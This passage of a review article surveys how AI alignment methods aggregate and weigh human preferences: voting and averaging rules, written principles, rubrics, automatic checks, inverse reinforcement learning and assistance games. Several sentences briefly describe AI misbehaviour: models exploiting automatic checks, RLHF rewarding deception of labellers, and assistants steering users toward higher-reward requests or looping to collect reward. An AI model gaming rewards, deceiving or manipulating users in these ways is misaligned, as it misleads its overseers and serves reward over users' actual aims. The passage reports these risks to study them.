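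The proposed repair, the sign estimator, replaces the log loss with a count of mistakes. A mistake is any pair where the reward model scores the rejected answer higher, regardless of the size of the gap. This amounts to following the majority on each pair, even though the aim is to protect minorities with strong preferences. It works if disagreement is symmetric, meaning that for every person who likes an answer more than average, someone else likes it less by the same amount. The majority's choice then always has the higher average utility, much as the median of a symmetric distribution equals its mean. Disagreement in the opening example is not symmetric, and the sign estimator would choose A at s = 10, as RLHF does.

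The team tested the sign estimator on 200 people simulated by GPT-4o-mini from summaries of real survey answers. They measured the angle between the learned weights and the weights for true average utility, where 0° is a perfect match and 90° means no relation. The error was 63° for RLHF and 41° for the sign estimator. The learned reward disagreed with average utility on about 12% of pairs under RLHF and 8% under the sign estimator. The simulated people did not satisfy the symmetry assumption exactly, so the method can work despite some asymmetry, though real populations may be less symmetric. The method also needs a lot of data. Its error shrinks with the cube root of the number of comparisons, so halving the error takes about eight times as many comparisons.

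Shirali and colleagues prove that anonymous choices can't reliably rank answers by average utility. If each comparison comes with a second one from the same person, they can estimate how much preferences vary and add a correction to the DPO loss. If every type of user labels every pair, they can use a loss that leads to the right policy, but it learns only from pairs on which all types agree. They prove that no loss for training the model directly can also make correct use of the pairs on which types disagree.

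Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed distributional reward models, which predict a range of scores for each answer instead of one number. If everyone rates one answer 0.5, while half the users rate another 0 and half rate it 1, the two answers have the same average, but the second has a much wider range, so a developer could treat it with more caution. The range is hard to learn because, as Halpern and colleagues point out, one choice per person isn't enough to tell an indifferent population from one that splits evenly between strong opposing views. Unless developers collect more data from each person, the predicted range depends on the model's assumptions.

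### Different answers for different groups

A single policy for all users cannot satisfy everyone when their preferences conflict. If half of users value only A and half value only B, every mixture of the two gives an average utility of 0.5, while giving each user the answer they value yields 1. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends Nash learning to systems that have some information about their users. The developer lists groups, which may overlap, in advance, and the method learns one policy that depends on the groups a user belongs to. During training, it keeps a separate set of answer probabilities for each group, mixes the sets that apply to the current user and updates them after that user's choice.

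With enough data, no fixed mixture of answers beats the policy on average within any listed group, so Gölz and colleagues' distortion bound holds for every group at once. If the members of a group share a favorite answer and the KL limit allows that answer, the group's distortion approaches 1.

Brodkey and colleagues tested this by simulating one comparison per person from 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees. They defined six overlapping groups by traits such as age and coffee expertise, with one group containing everyone. The table shows the average distortion for the worst-served group. The second study used ratings from a language model imitating people with different backgrounds.

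| Method | Coffee | Answers to "Why is the sky blue?" |
|---|---|---|
| Groupwise learning | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| Nash learning | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| Random choice | 1.12 | 1.74 |

In the coffee study, Nash learning served the worst-off group less well than choosing at random. It raised the population's average utility by lowering utility for several groups, which its guarantee permits. The groupwise method did better in both studies, but it only chose among four or six fixed options and did not train a language model. It also needs information about users when they ask their questions, and it protects only groups that have been explicitly listed.

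*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a single policy that divides its answers in proportion to the size of each group. In the opening example, it would give A about 60% of the time and B about 40%. Average utility would be 0.22, compared with 0.12 for always giving A and 0.36 for always giving B.

### Whether intensity is comparable between people

All these averages assume that one person's 0.9 and another's 0.2 are on the same scale, but we can't determine a common scale from people's choices alone. If we multiply all the utilities of B's supporters in the opening example by 0.3, they still rank every answer and every gamble the same way. But the strength of their preference for B falls from 0.9 to 0.27, and average utility now favors A by 0.12 to 0.108.

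Bradley–Terry models of disagreement make this choice of scale implicitly by assuming that everyone has the same s. How consistently a person chooses then determines how much they count as caring, so a decisive person counts as caring more than a hesitant one. Rescaling each person's utilities to run from 0 to 1 instead magnifies the trivial preferences of someone who finds all the answers about equally good. Money provides a common unit but gives richer labelers more influence.

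Utilitarians accept such a scale because they think strong preferences should count for more. *The Sign Estimator* appeals to a 1955 theorem by the economist John Harsanyi, which derives a weighted sum of individual utilities from axioms about rational choice. The theorem does not specify the weights, so it supports adding utilities but does not settle how to compare them across people.

Shirali and colleagues also argue for averaging utilities rather than using rules that protect the worst-off. Each person's utility has an arbitrary zero, and moving it should not change the decision. Suppose a rule selects the answer whose least satisfied user has the highest utility. If we add 5 to all the utilities of B's supporters, the rule selects A, and if we add 5 to those of A's supporters, it selects B. B's average utility is 0.24 higher than A's in both cases. This is a good argument against applying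 such rules to rewards learned from comparisons. It has less force if people can report absolute satisfaction, and it leaves the choice of unit unresolved, since rescaling one person's utilities changes the average.

Averaging also ignores how utility is spread among users. Halpern and colleagues compare an answer worth 2 to everyone with one worth 3 to half the users and 1 to the rest. Both answers average 2, but multiplying people's utilities instead of adding them favors the first. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) relates this dispute to an older one between Harsanyi and the philosopher John Rawls, who gave priority to the people who are worst off.

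Voting approaches count choices, so they don't need to put people's preferences on a common scale. Nobody has to decide whether one person's 0.9 is larger than another's, and people can't gain influence by overstating how much they care. The drawback is that voting can hurt people such as B's supporters, who lose 0.9 each so that a slightly larger group can gain 0.2. Giving everyone an equal vote is also a judgment about how to weigh people, though one that many find easier to defend.

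Nash learning can run without a common scale for different people's utilities, but the proof that it loses at most a factor of about s/2 in average utility requires one, because the average is undefined otherwise. A developer who rejects comparisons between people can still defend the method by arguing that no rival would win a majority against it, but cannot measure how much the losing 40% gave up.

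## Written principles, rubrics and automatic checks in place of preferences

Voting rules and average utility count preferences differently, but both assume that an AI model should satisfy them. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan et al., 2024) rejects that assumption. It argues that developers should train an assistant to meet the standards of a good assistant, and should use people's preferences only as evidence of what those standards require. If this is right, measuring preference strength more accurately improves the estimate of the wrong quantity. The assumption is common. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, a review of 94 papers, found that most never define human values and use preferences as a stand-in.

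### Why a strong preference can be a poor guide

Suppose a user is furious with a former colleague and would pay $500 for a message that humiliates the colleague. The amount may accurately measure how much the user wants the message, and an assistant that gave more help to stronger preferences would help more as the user got angrier. A good assistant would try to talk the user out of sending it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that preferences derive from a person's values and reasons, and that a wish formed in anger can conflict with those values and reasons.

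Preferences also change, and people adapt them to their circumstances, including addiction and oppression. A developer could aim for what people would want if they knew more, which handles changes that come from learning. This approach doesn't settle which preferences count when someone deliberately adopts a new way of life, because neither the old preferences nor the new ones are better informed.

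People can't always rank their options. A person choosing between two careers may prefer neither, yet not consider them equally good. A reward model still gives each career a score, and training teaches the assistant to steer people toward the higher-scoring one. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think a good assistant would help the person make an informed choice and stay neutral about which career they choose. They accept a single reward for narrow tasks such as buying groceries, where people readily trade quality against cost.

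Zhi-Xuan and colleagues themselves point out that much of this criticism applies more to how researchers describe RLHF than to how they use it. Labelers usually judge how helpful, harmless or truthful an answer is rather than say what they want for themselves, so their choices are already data about a standard. Developers who use a standard still have to decide how much worse a wrong drug dose is than a clumsy sentence, but they are now judging how serious a failure is rather than how strongly anyone wants something.

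The argument also conflicts with Whitfill and Slocum's requirement that rewards for different prompts share a scale. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues warn that an assistant maximizing such rewards over a long interaction has a reason to steer the user toward requests with higher rewards. If helping with a poem earns up to 10 and helping with a tax return earns up to 2, it gains by steering the user toward poems. They suggest an assistant that ranks its options within a series of requests but treats different series as incomparable, though they don't know how to build this into large systems. The conflict disappears if each prompt is a separate training example, because the model then can't influence which prompt comes next.

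The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the best-known defense of preferences. In a passage from his 2019 book, quoted in Gardels's *Human-Compatible AI*, Russell calls "putting in values" the mistake to avoid, because values are so hard to get right and an error could be catastrophic. His essay *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* argues that people can seldom specify an objective completely, so a machine should stay uncertain about what they want and keep learning from their behavior. Russell uses "preference" broadly, to cover how someone's whole life goes, so in his sense the angry user may well prefer never to have sent the message.

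The two sides overlap. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' good assistant is also unsure what its user wants, and Russell told Gardels that one person's right to life always outweighs another's religious belief, which is hard to distinguish from a standard. Russell's warning still applies to all the methods below, because a written standard is an objective that someone specified in advance and may have left incomplete.

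### AI feedback under written principles

Anthropic introduced Constitutional AI in 2022. The method uses a constitution, a list of principles in plain English, such as an instruction to choose the less harmful answer. In the first stage, a model answers a harmful request, criticizes its answer against one principle and rewrites it. Developers then train the model to give the rewritten answers directly. In the second stage, the model writes two answers to each prompt, and an AI judge picks the one that better follows a randomly chosen principle. Developers train a reward model on these choices and use it to train the model with reinforcement learning, as in ordinary RLHF.

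Constitutional AI keeps the pairwise comparison but replaces human labelers with an AI judge for harmlessness. Anthropic still used human comparisons for helpfulness. The judge's probability for each answer served as a soft label. When the judge reasoned step by step, Anthropic limited that probability to between 40% and 60%. A 60% label corresponds to a target reward gap of 0.41 between the two answers, so the target could not be larger than that, however dangerous the worse answer was.

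A narrow principle makes the judge's task easier. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) argues that deciding whether an answer helps with illegal activity takes less discretion than deciding which of two answers is safer overall. The paper adds that many principles are too vague to have this advantage. Principles can also conflict, and if the list doesn't rank them, the judge has to decide which one matters more.

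AI judges have biases. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (Song, 2026) describes judges that favor longer answers, answers in a particular position and answers from their own family of models. Human labelers often favor longer answers too. Developers can correct for length, show each pair in both orders and use a judge from another family. The effect of position can be large. *RLBFF* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a study from Nvidia, tested one judge that picked the better answer 77.1% of the time when it came first and 65.1% when it came second.

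Deciding who should write the principles is harder. Developers could infer them from preference data, but *Beyond Preferences* (2026) notes that one choice can fit several unrelated or even conflicting reasons. Someone who prefers the shorter and more accurate of two answers may care about either quality. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want society to decide the standards collectively. *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) objects that people with harmful values may negotiate standards that endorse those values, and proposes a fixed minimum that comes first. Somebody then has to set that minimum. *Positive Alignment* (2026) warns that an assistant trained to promote people's long-term good might paternalistically resist what they ask for. It also asks whether individuals, companies or democratic institutions have the standing to define that good.

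Preference data only partly avoid this problem. In its guidelines for HelpSteer2, Nvidia told annotators which flaws justified a "much better" rating, so it was already setting a standard.

### Training a model to reason over a specification

With Constitutional AI, the judge consults the principles, and the model being trained receives only the resulting rewards. OpenAI's deliberative alignment, published in December 2024, teaches the model to recall and apply the rules itself. Developers give a reasoning model a prompt together with the relevant part of the company's safety specification, and the model writes out reasoning that refers to the rules before it answers. They use a judge that can read the same rules to filter out weak examples. They then delete the rules from the prompts and train the model on the remaining examples, so it has to recall the rules without being given them. Reinforcement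 learning follows, again with a judge that can read the rules.

A specification can state importance in words, such as that accuracy comes before tone, or that no benefit justifies helping someone build a biological weapon. The second rule is hard to write as a weight, because in a weighted sum enough small gains outweigh any loss. Training can only approximate such a rule, since the judge's verdict is still converted to a number before it reaches the model.

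### How a rubric represents importance

A rubric breaks a standard into criteria that a judge can check one at a time. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, compute the reward as

r = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + w_k c_k) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + w_k).

Here c_j is 1 if the answer meets criterion j and 0 if it doesn't, and w_j is that criterion's weight. In the experiments, essential criteria have a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. Avoiding a listed pitfall has a weight of 0.9.

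Suppose a parent asks how much of a painkiller to give a child. Answer A is correct but badly written, and answer B is well written but gives the wrong dose. The table compares Gunjal and colleagues' weights with a set that stresses safety.

| Criterion | Safety-first weight | Gunjal and colleagues' weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the correct dose | 10 | 1.0 | Yes | No |
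| Explains when to see a doctor | 4 | 0.7 | Yes | Yes |
| Has a clear layout | 1 | 0.3 | No | Yes |
| Has a warm tone | 1 | 0.3 | No | Yes |
| Avoids repetition | 1 | 0.3 | No | Yes |
| Has correct spelling | 1 | 0.3 | No | Yes |

With the safety-first weights, A scores 14/18, or 0.78, and B scores 8/18, or 0.44. B loses 10 points for the wrong dose and gains only 4 from its four stylistic advantages. With the other weights, A scores 1.7/2.9, or 0.59, and B scores 1.9/2.9, or 0.66, so the answer with the wrong dose scores higher.

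The result depends on the number of criteria as well as their weights. If the rubric's author drops one of the four stylistic criteria, A wins again under Gunjal and colleagues' weights, by 0.65 to 0.62. If the author keeps all four and also lists the dangerous dose as a pitfall, A wins by 0.68 to 0.50. A rubric therefore represents the importance of each criterion directly, which a pairwise choice can't do, but the rubric's author decides that importance. In the main experiments, a language model wrote 7 to 20 criteria for each prompt from a reference answer and labeled each one essential, important, optional or a pitfall.

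Dividing by the total weight keeps every reward between 0 and 1 but distorts comparisons between prompts. Correcting the dose in the example raises the reward by 10/18, or 0.56, while correcting the spelling on a proofreading prompt whose only criterion is correct spelling raises it by 1. Even if the weights are right within each prompt, the rewards can misrepresent how much an improvement on one prompt matters compared with an improvement on another. Whitfill and Slocum think preference strength matters most in these comparisons between prompts.

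The training algorithm can also remove differences in scale. Gunjal and colleagues use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several answers to a prompt and compares each reward with the group's average. The standard form of GRPO then divides the difference by the group's standard deviation. If half the answers score 0.78 and half score 0.44, the better ones get a value of +1 and the worse ones −1. They would get the same values if the scores were 0.51 and 0.50. When a group contains three or more different scores, GRPO still preserves their relative spacing.

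Gunjal and colleagues also tried giving the judge the whole rubric, with its labels, and asking for a single score from 1 to 10. This worked better overall than the weighted sum, but nobody can then say exactly how much each criterion counted.

Other methods learn parts of the rubric from data. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) treats criteria like exam questions and uses their wording to predict how hard each one is to meet and how sharply it separates good answers from bad. The method beat ordinary GRPO by 1.7 points on average. But neither quantity measures how important a criterion is. A safety criterion that nearly every answer meets separates very few of them, even if failing it would be disastrous.

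*RUBRIC-ARROW* (2026) trains a rubric writer and a judge so that their scores reproduce people's pairwise choices. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses a trained rubric writer and judge to label new answers for DPO or reward them in reinforcement learning. The main limitation of pairwise choices is that they may not show that a correct dose matters more than correct spelling, and a rubric writer trained on those choices inherits this limitation.

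### Rewards from automatic checks

When a program can verify an answer, developers need neither a judge nor weights. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), an answer earns a reward of 1 if it matches the answer key or its code passes the tests, and 0 otherwise. Gunjal and colleagues note that this is a rubric with a single criterion. Programs can also check whether an answer follows exact instructions, such as using a certain word three times.

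A pass-or-fail reward says nothing about the stakes, since a homework sum and a dose calculation both earn 1. With standard GRPO, the difficulty of the prompt then determines how strongly training reinforces a success. If a share p of the sampled answers passes, each passing answer gets a value of

√((1 − p) / p).

With 16 sampled answers, each passing answer gets a weight of 3.9 if only one passes, 1 if eight pass and 0.26 if fifteen pass. Training therefore reinforces the rarest successes most strongly, whether or not those successes matter. If all the answers pass or all fail, the prompt has no effect on training.

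Automatic checks can reject correct answers. In an example from Wang and colleagues, the program's stored answer is "3 hours" and it rejects "180 minutes". Models can also learn to exploit a check. The method works only where the program has a correct answer to use, as *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) stresses, so it cannot be used to grade a letter of condolence.

For such tasks, developers can use rubrics. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, describes a method that collects criteria from the web for each open-ended question. It also cites a study in which combining verifiable rewards for closed problems with rubric rewards for open questions worked better than using either alone. Rubrics can help even where a check exists, because they can penalize faulty reasoning that reaches the right answer.

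### Experiments with principles and rubrics

Wang and colleagues ran the closest comparison with Bradley–Terry training. They used HelpSteer3, in which annotators wrote short comments on each answer. A language model extracted principles from these comments, each with a yes-or-no verdict, such as "code readability: no". The team kept only principles that all the annotators of an answer raised in similar terms, about 100,000 out of 1.2 million. They then trained a reward model to predict whether an answer meets a given principle. The reward is the log odds of "yes".

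The baseline was a Bradley–Terry model trained on preferences between answers to the same prompts. The table shows accuracy on three benchmarks, including PrincipleBench, which the team built to test qualities such as clarity and relevance.

| Reward model | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | PrincipleBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 78.5 | 68.9 | 89.5 |
| Principles, chosen to suit each test category | 83.6 | 76.3 | 91.6 |
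| Principles, always "accuracy of information" | 81.9 | 70.9 | – |

The middle row overstates the advantage, because the team told the model which principle to apply in each category, and a Bradley–Terry model can't use that information. When the model judged accuracy in every category, its lead shrank from 5.1 to 3.4 points on RM-Bench and from 7.4 to 2.0 on JudgeBench.

On RM-Bench's hard pairs, where the wrong answer has the more elaborate style, the principle-based model scored 80.5 and the Bradley–Terry model 64.2. On the easy pairs, the Bradley–Terry model scored higher, 89.2 to 85.5. This suggests that training on comparisons led the Bradley–Terry model to reward style, and that asking about a named principle reduces this tendency.

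Wang and colleagues also trained the model Qwen3-32B with each kind of reward. Its score on Arena-Hard v2 rose from 44.0 to 55.6 with principles and to 47.5 with the Bradley–Terry model. On WildBench, another test of general helpfulness, it rose from 67.6 to 70.3 with principles and fell to 67.4 with the Bradley–Terry model. But the principle-based judge reasoned at length before each verdict, while the Bradley–Terry model gave its score immediately, so the difference may come from the reasoning as well as the principles.

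These experiments don't test whether importance matters, because no principle had a weight and the team discarded verdicts of "partially". The improvement came from richer human feedback and explicit criteria, with no information about which failures were serious. *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback*, a survey from August 2026, analyzes the same dataset and finds that scores and comments add only modest information about which answer annotators preferred beyond what their choices show. The two findings are compatible, because comments can help a reward model recognize correct answers without helping it predict annotators' overall preferences.

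Checklists have also improved instruction following. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) describes automatically generated checklists for 130,000 instructions, some with programs that check individual items. Training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on rankings from these checklists raised its scores on three benchmarks by 5.4% to 6.9% of their starting values, while other kinds of AI feedback gave mixed results. Two of the three benchmarks, like the checklists, measure how many of a prompt's requirements an answer satisfies.

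Gunjal and colleagues compared rubrics with an AI judge's direct scores, not with a preference reward model. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 3,500 medical prompts and tested it on 1,000 others from HealthBench, a benchmark of clinical conversations.

| Source of the reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Judge's 1–10 score | 23.9% |
| Judge's 1–10 score, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric that an AI model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
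| Rubric that an AI model wrote with a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Rubric that people wrote | 34.8% |

On HealthBench, rubrics added 8 points when no reference answer was available and 4 points when one was. The test suits the method because HealthBench grades answers with physicians' rubrics. But in a separate experiment, rubric training also improved accuracy on multiple-choice science questions by up to 7% relative to direct scoring. A generic list of criteria used for every prompt did worse than rubrics written for each prompt.

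*JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points the other way. In the study, 51 lawyers assessed answers to 30 legal tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the answers at three levels of quality, following instructions about traits such as depth, precision and nuance. For each task, a lawyer either compared the answers in pairs or scored them with a rubric that legal experts had written.

| Measure | Pairwise comparison | Rubric |
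|---|---|---|
| Places the higher-quality answer first | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Correlation with the intended ranking, after pooling lawyers' judgments | 0.91 | 0.15 |
| Median time per judgment | 1.9 minutes | 4.7 minutes |

When the team compared rubric scores criterion by criterion, answers of different quality tied about three-quarters of the time. When the scores differed, the better answer scored higher more often than not. Eight AI judges also ranked the better answer higher more often when they compared pairs than when they used the rubrics.

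Length explains part of the result, because the better answers were usually longer. Yang and colleagues regenerated some of the weaker answers to reverse which answer in each pair was longer, and estimated that about 66% of the comparisons' advantage over chance was associated with length. If that share held for all comparisons, lawyers would have been right about 56% of the time without the effect of length, close to the rubric's 54%. Length may also have affected the rubric scores, and a longer legal answer can be better because it covers more exceptions.

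The rubrics may also have tested different qualities from the ones the team varied. Yang and colleagues studied only evaluation, so it is still unknown which kind of judgment would train a better legal assistant. Their results are still a reason for caution in fields where experts recognize good work more easily than they can list its features, because weighting a rubric's items doesn't help if the rubric leaves out the quality that matters.

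### What developers combine in practice

Laboratories combine these methods. Wang and colleagues report that recent open-weight models, including Google's Gemma, train with both RLHF and verifiable rewards. DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, learned mathematics and coding mainly from automatic checks, but its final training stage also used preference reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness. OpenAI has asked a language model yes-or-no questions about refusals, such as whether they include a brief apology, and added the results to the score of a reward model trained for helpfulness.

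Human comparisons remain common in general assistance, where no program can check the answer. *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* states that most large-scale systems still rely mainly on binary preference labels because such labels are easy to collect. Song describes a shift from human to AI judges, though the format of the comparison often stays the same.

A developer who combines rewards must also decide how strongly each one counts. A code test gives 0 or 1, while a comparison-trained reward model's scores can span more than 30 points. If the developer adds the two, the test hardly affects the total unless it gets a large weight, and that weight determines how much apparent helpfulness training will trade for working code. If each prompt has only one kind of reward, standard GRPO removes the difference in scale, and the balance depends largely on how many prompts of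 each kind the developer includes.

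## Learning goals from behaviour, corrections and conversation

People reveal what they want in other ways than by choosing between two answers. They do a job themselves, correct an assistant's draft, or spend an hour on a detail that nobody asked them to check. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) treats all of these, comparisons included, as noisy choices that provide evidence about a single reward:

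P(option) = exp(s × r(option)) / (sum of exp(s × r) over all the options).

A comparison has only two options, so the formula becomes Bradley–Terry. In a demonstration, the options are all the things the person could have done, so a single demonstration can count against many alternatives at once, provided the developer knows which alternatives the person had. In a correction, the options are all the changes the person could have made. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) applies the same scheme to six kinds of feedback, including ratings.

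### What accepted costs reveal

Reinforcement learning looks for behavior that earns a high reward. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) starts from a person's behavior and looks for a reward that would explain it. Usually many rewards fit, and a reward of zero for everything fits any behavior, because it makes every action equally good.

What people are willing to give up narrows down the possibilities. Suppose an editor can fix clumsy sentences or check a drug dose, and the time each job takes varies. If a job is worth u minutes to her and takes c minutes, the formula puts the chance that she does it at 1 / (1 + exp(−s × (u − c))). She does it half the time when it takes exactly as many minutes as it is worth to her.

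| | Fixing clumsy sentences | Checking a drug dose |
|---|---|---|
| Time at which she does the job 88% of the time | 1 minute | 20 minutes |
| Time at which she does it 50% of the time | 3 minutes | 40 minutes |
| Value of the job, u | 3 minutes | 40 minutes |
| Choice sharpness, s, per minute | 1 | 0.1 |
| Reward gap from choices that cost her nothing, s × u | 3 | 4 |

If the editor only compared finished texts, she would choose the better style 95% of the time and the correct dose 98% of the time. RLHF would learn reward gaps of 3 and 4, although she values the correct dose 13 times as much as the better style. Varying the time at stake separates u from s, which ordinary comparisons can't do. The calculation assumes that she knows how long each job takes, that every minute is worth the same to her, and that she is equally consistent when no time is at stake.

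*Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) reviews language model alignment as a form of IRL. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Leqi and Nagpal, 2026) introduces a method called PARED, which describes each answer by a small set of features and trains a simple classifier to tell expert answers from the model's own. Using the classifier as the reward improved results both in picking among finished answers and in reinforcement learning.

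PARED's weights reflect how experts differ from the current model, so they are a poor guide to what experts care about most. If the model already gets drug doses right as often as experts do, a feature for correct doses can't help the classifier and may get no weight. Retraining the classifier as the model changes can restore the weight, but only after the model has started to get doses wrong.

### Assistance games

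In inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), the AI usually just observes the person. In an assistance game, the person and the AI act together. They share one reward, which depends on a goal that only the person knows at the start. The AI has to work out the goal from what the person does while helping to achieve it.

Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) argue in *AssistanceZero* that assistance games remove two flaws of RLHF. First, RLHF can reward deception, because labelers can approve an answer that has fooled them. In an assistance game, the reward depends on the user's true goal. Second, RLHF gives a model little reason to ask what the user meant, because it rewards single answers that look good immediately.

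Whether an assistant should ask before acting depends on how strongly the user prefers some outcomes to others. Suppose an assistant is 90% sure that a user wants some old files deleted. Deleting them is worth 1 if the assistant is right and −10 if it is wrong, keeping them is worth 0, and asking subtracts 0.2. Deleting immediately averages 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 10 = −0.1, while asking first averages 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7, so the assistant should ask. If a wrong deletion were worth −1 instead, deleting immediately would average 0.8, and the assistant should delete without asking, even though the user's ranking of the outcomes is the same.

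Laidlaw and colleagues, who include Stuart Russell, used the game Minecraft to build the largest test so far. A player and an assistant build a house from a plan that only the player can see. Each block that either of them places or removes correctly earns 1 point, and each mistake loses 1. The test has more than 10^400 possible goals, compared with fewer than 20 in earlier work.

PPO mostly failed because the assistant's guesses about the house were usually wrong early in training, so it learned to build almost nothing. AssistanceZero separates guessing from acting. One part of its neural network predicts which block belongs in each position, and another predicts what the player will do next. It then uses these predictions to search possible sequences of moves, much as the program AlphaZero does in chess. With the same simulated player, AssistanceZero built 27% of the house and the best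 version of PPO built 7%.

The team also trained an assistant to predict what a player would do next, as a code autocomplete tool does, and then fine-tuned it to imitate an expert human assistant. The table shows results with a more realistic simulated player.

| Assistant | Player's building actions | Share of the house built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| None | 245 | – |
| Prediction only | 240 | 2% |
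| Prediction, then imitation of an expert | 241 | 3% |
| AssistanceZero | 179 | 26% |

Sixteen people then each built a house once alone and once with each of three assistants. They rated AssistanceZero 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, the imitation-trained assistant 1.7 and an expert human 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Some were impressed that the assistant removed the remaining wrong blocks after they had removed one or two.

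The experiment is good evidence that an AI can infer a complicated goal from behavior and corrections. It is weaker evidence against RLHF, because the comparison didn't include an RLHF assistant. Laidlaw and colleagues explain that they left one out because people would struggle to judge single moves, such as a step to the left. The imitation-trained assistant also learned from only nine recorded sessions with an expert. And because every block counts equally, the experiment doesn't test whether an assistant can learn which parts of a goal matter most to someone.

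### Judging the decision or the result

To infer a goal from a choice, a developer has to know what the person was judging. When people compare clips of an agent at work, RLHF usually assumes that they prefer the clip with the higher total reward. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people judge how good the agent's decisions were. They measure this by regret:

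regret = V(start) − (reward during the clip + V(end)).

Here V is the highest total reward an agent can still earn from a given position. Suppose each step gives a reward of −1 and the goal is five steps away, so V(start) is −5. A clip of an agent taking two steps toward the goal has a regret of −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0. A clip of an agent taking two steps away has a regret of −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. Both clips have a total reward of −2, so the usual account predicts that people choose each one half the time. The regret account predicts that they choose the first clip 98% of the time.

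Knox and colleagues tested the two accounts with a delivery game. They taught 50 people how much money each event in the game was worth, and collected 1,812 choices between short clips. Regret predicted the choices better, with an average log loss of 0.57, against 0.62 for total reward and 0.69 for guessing. When agents were trained on 18 to 90 of these choices, those trained with the regret account reached near-optimal driving more often. With 180 or more choices, agents trained with either account always reached it.

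Choices based on regret can also reveal magnitudes even when people choose consistently. In one of Knox and colleagues' examples, an agent can stay safe and get 0, or take a gamble with equal chances of winning a prize and losing 10. People who judge results prefer a win to safety and safety to a loss, whether the prize is 9 or 11. If they judge decisions instead, they prefer the gamble when the prize is 11, even if they watch the agent lose, and safety when it is 9, even if they watch it win. Their choices then reveal whether the prize is more or less than 10. This works only if people can recognise a good decision.

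### How the wrong account distorts reward gaps

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) examines what happens when people judge by regret but the developer fits their choices as if they judged by total reward. In the walking example, the true reward is −1 for every step, but the fitted reward is 0 for a step toward the goal and −2 for a step away.

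An agent trained on this fitted reward still walks straight to the goal. But choices between clips of equal length determine only the gap between the two rewards, so 1.5 for a step forward and −0.5 for a step back would fit them equally well. An agent with those rewards gains 1 point each time it steps forward and back, and it can collect more reward by doing this forever than by finishing. In 75 of 1,080 simulated runs, using the fitted numbers as rewards gave a different result from taking the highest-scoring action at each step. In 73 of those 75, whether the agent could gain from such a loop correctly predicted which approach did better. Adding clips that continue after the task has ended, where every reward is zero, reduces the problem.

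Language models mostly avoid this problem because RLHF usually trains them on one answer at a time. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) notes that the differences between the two accounts largely disappear in this setting. On the regret account, an answer's score already includes its expected effect on the rest of the conversation. The problem returns if a developer adds up scores over many turns. If every good reply scores about 2, the model can raise its total by keeping the conversation going.

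*Policy-labeled Preference Learning* (2025) adds that a decision's value depends on what the agent does next. A good opening move is worth less if the agent then plays badly. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to written reasoning. Its method, RePO, adds a term to DPO that compares how likely the rest of an answer is under the model being trained and under the model that wrote it.

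With a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, RePO had a length-corrected win rate of 55% on AlpacaEval, compared with 33% for DPO and 52% for KTO. On Arena-Hard, KTO scored 64 and RePO 60. The preferred answers in the mathematics experiments were simply the correct ones, and the general preference data were synthetic. The results therefore support RePO as a training method, but they don't show that people judge chatbot answers by regret.

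### Learning from written critiques

A critique can state what is wrong with an answer and how to fix it. The survey *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) places methods on a scale from those that train on the full critique to those that reduce it to one number. Training on the full critique keeps the most information, but the model may learn to follow mistaken critiques.

Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested how much critiques add to scores in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*. A model answers, reads a critique and tries again. Users won't supply a critique every time, so the aim is to improve the first answer. One method trains the model to produce its revised answer immediately, with more weight on revisions that score well above its usual first attempts. The other method trains it to predict the critique. The table compares both with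 GRPO, which uses only the scores. The learner was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and a much larger Qwen3 model wrote the critiques.

| Test of the first answer | Scores only | Learning from revisions | Predicting critiques |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles (Knights and Knaves) | 37% | 80% | 88% |
| Mathematics (MATH500) | 53% | 55% | 57% |
| Stories (LitBench, out of 10) | 6.8 | 8.8 | 8.4 |

Learning from revisions worked much less well when Song and colleagues replaced each critique with a sentence stating only whether the answer was correct, so the content of the critiques mattered. Some of the gain may come from the larger model passing on its own skill, and human critics might help less.

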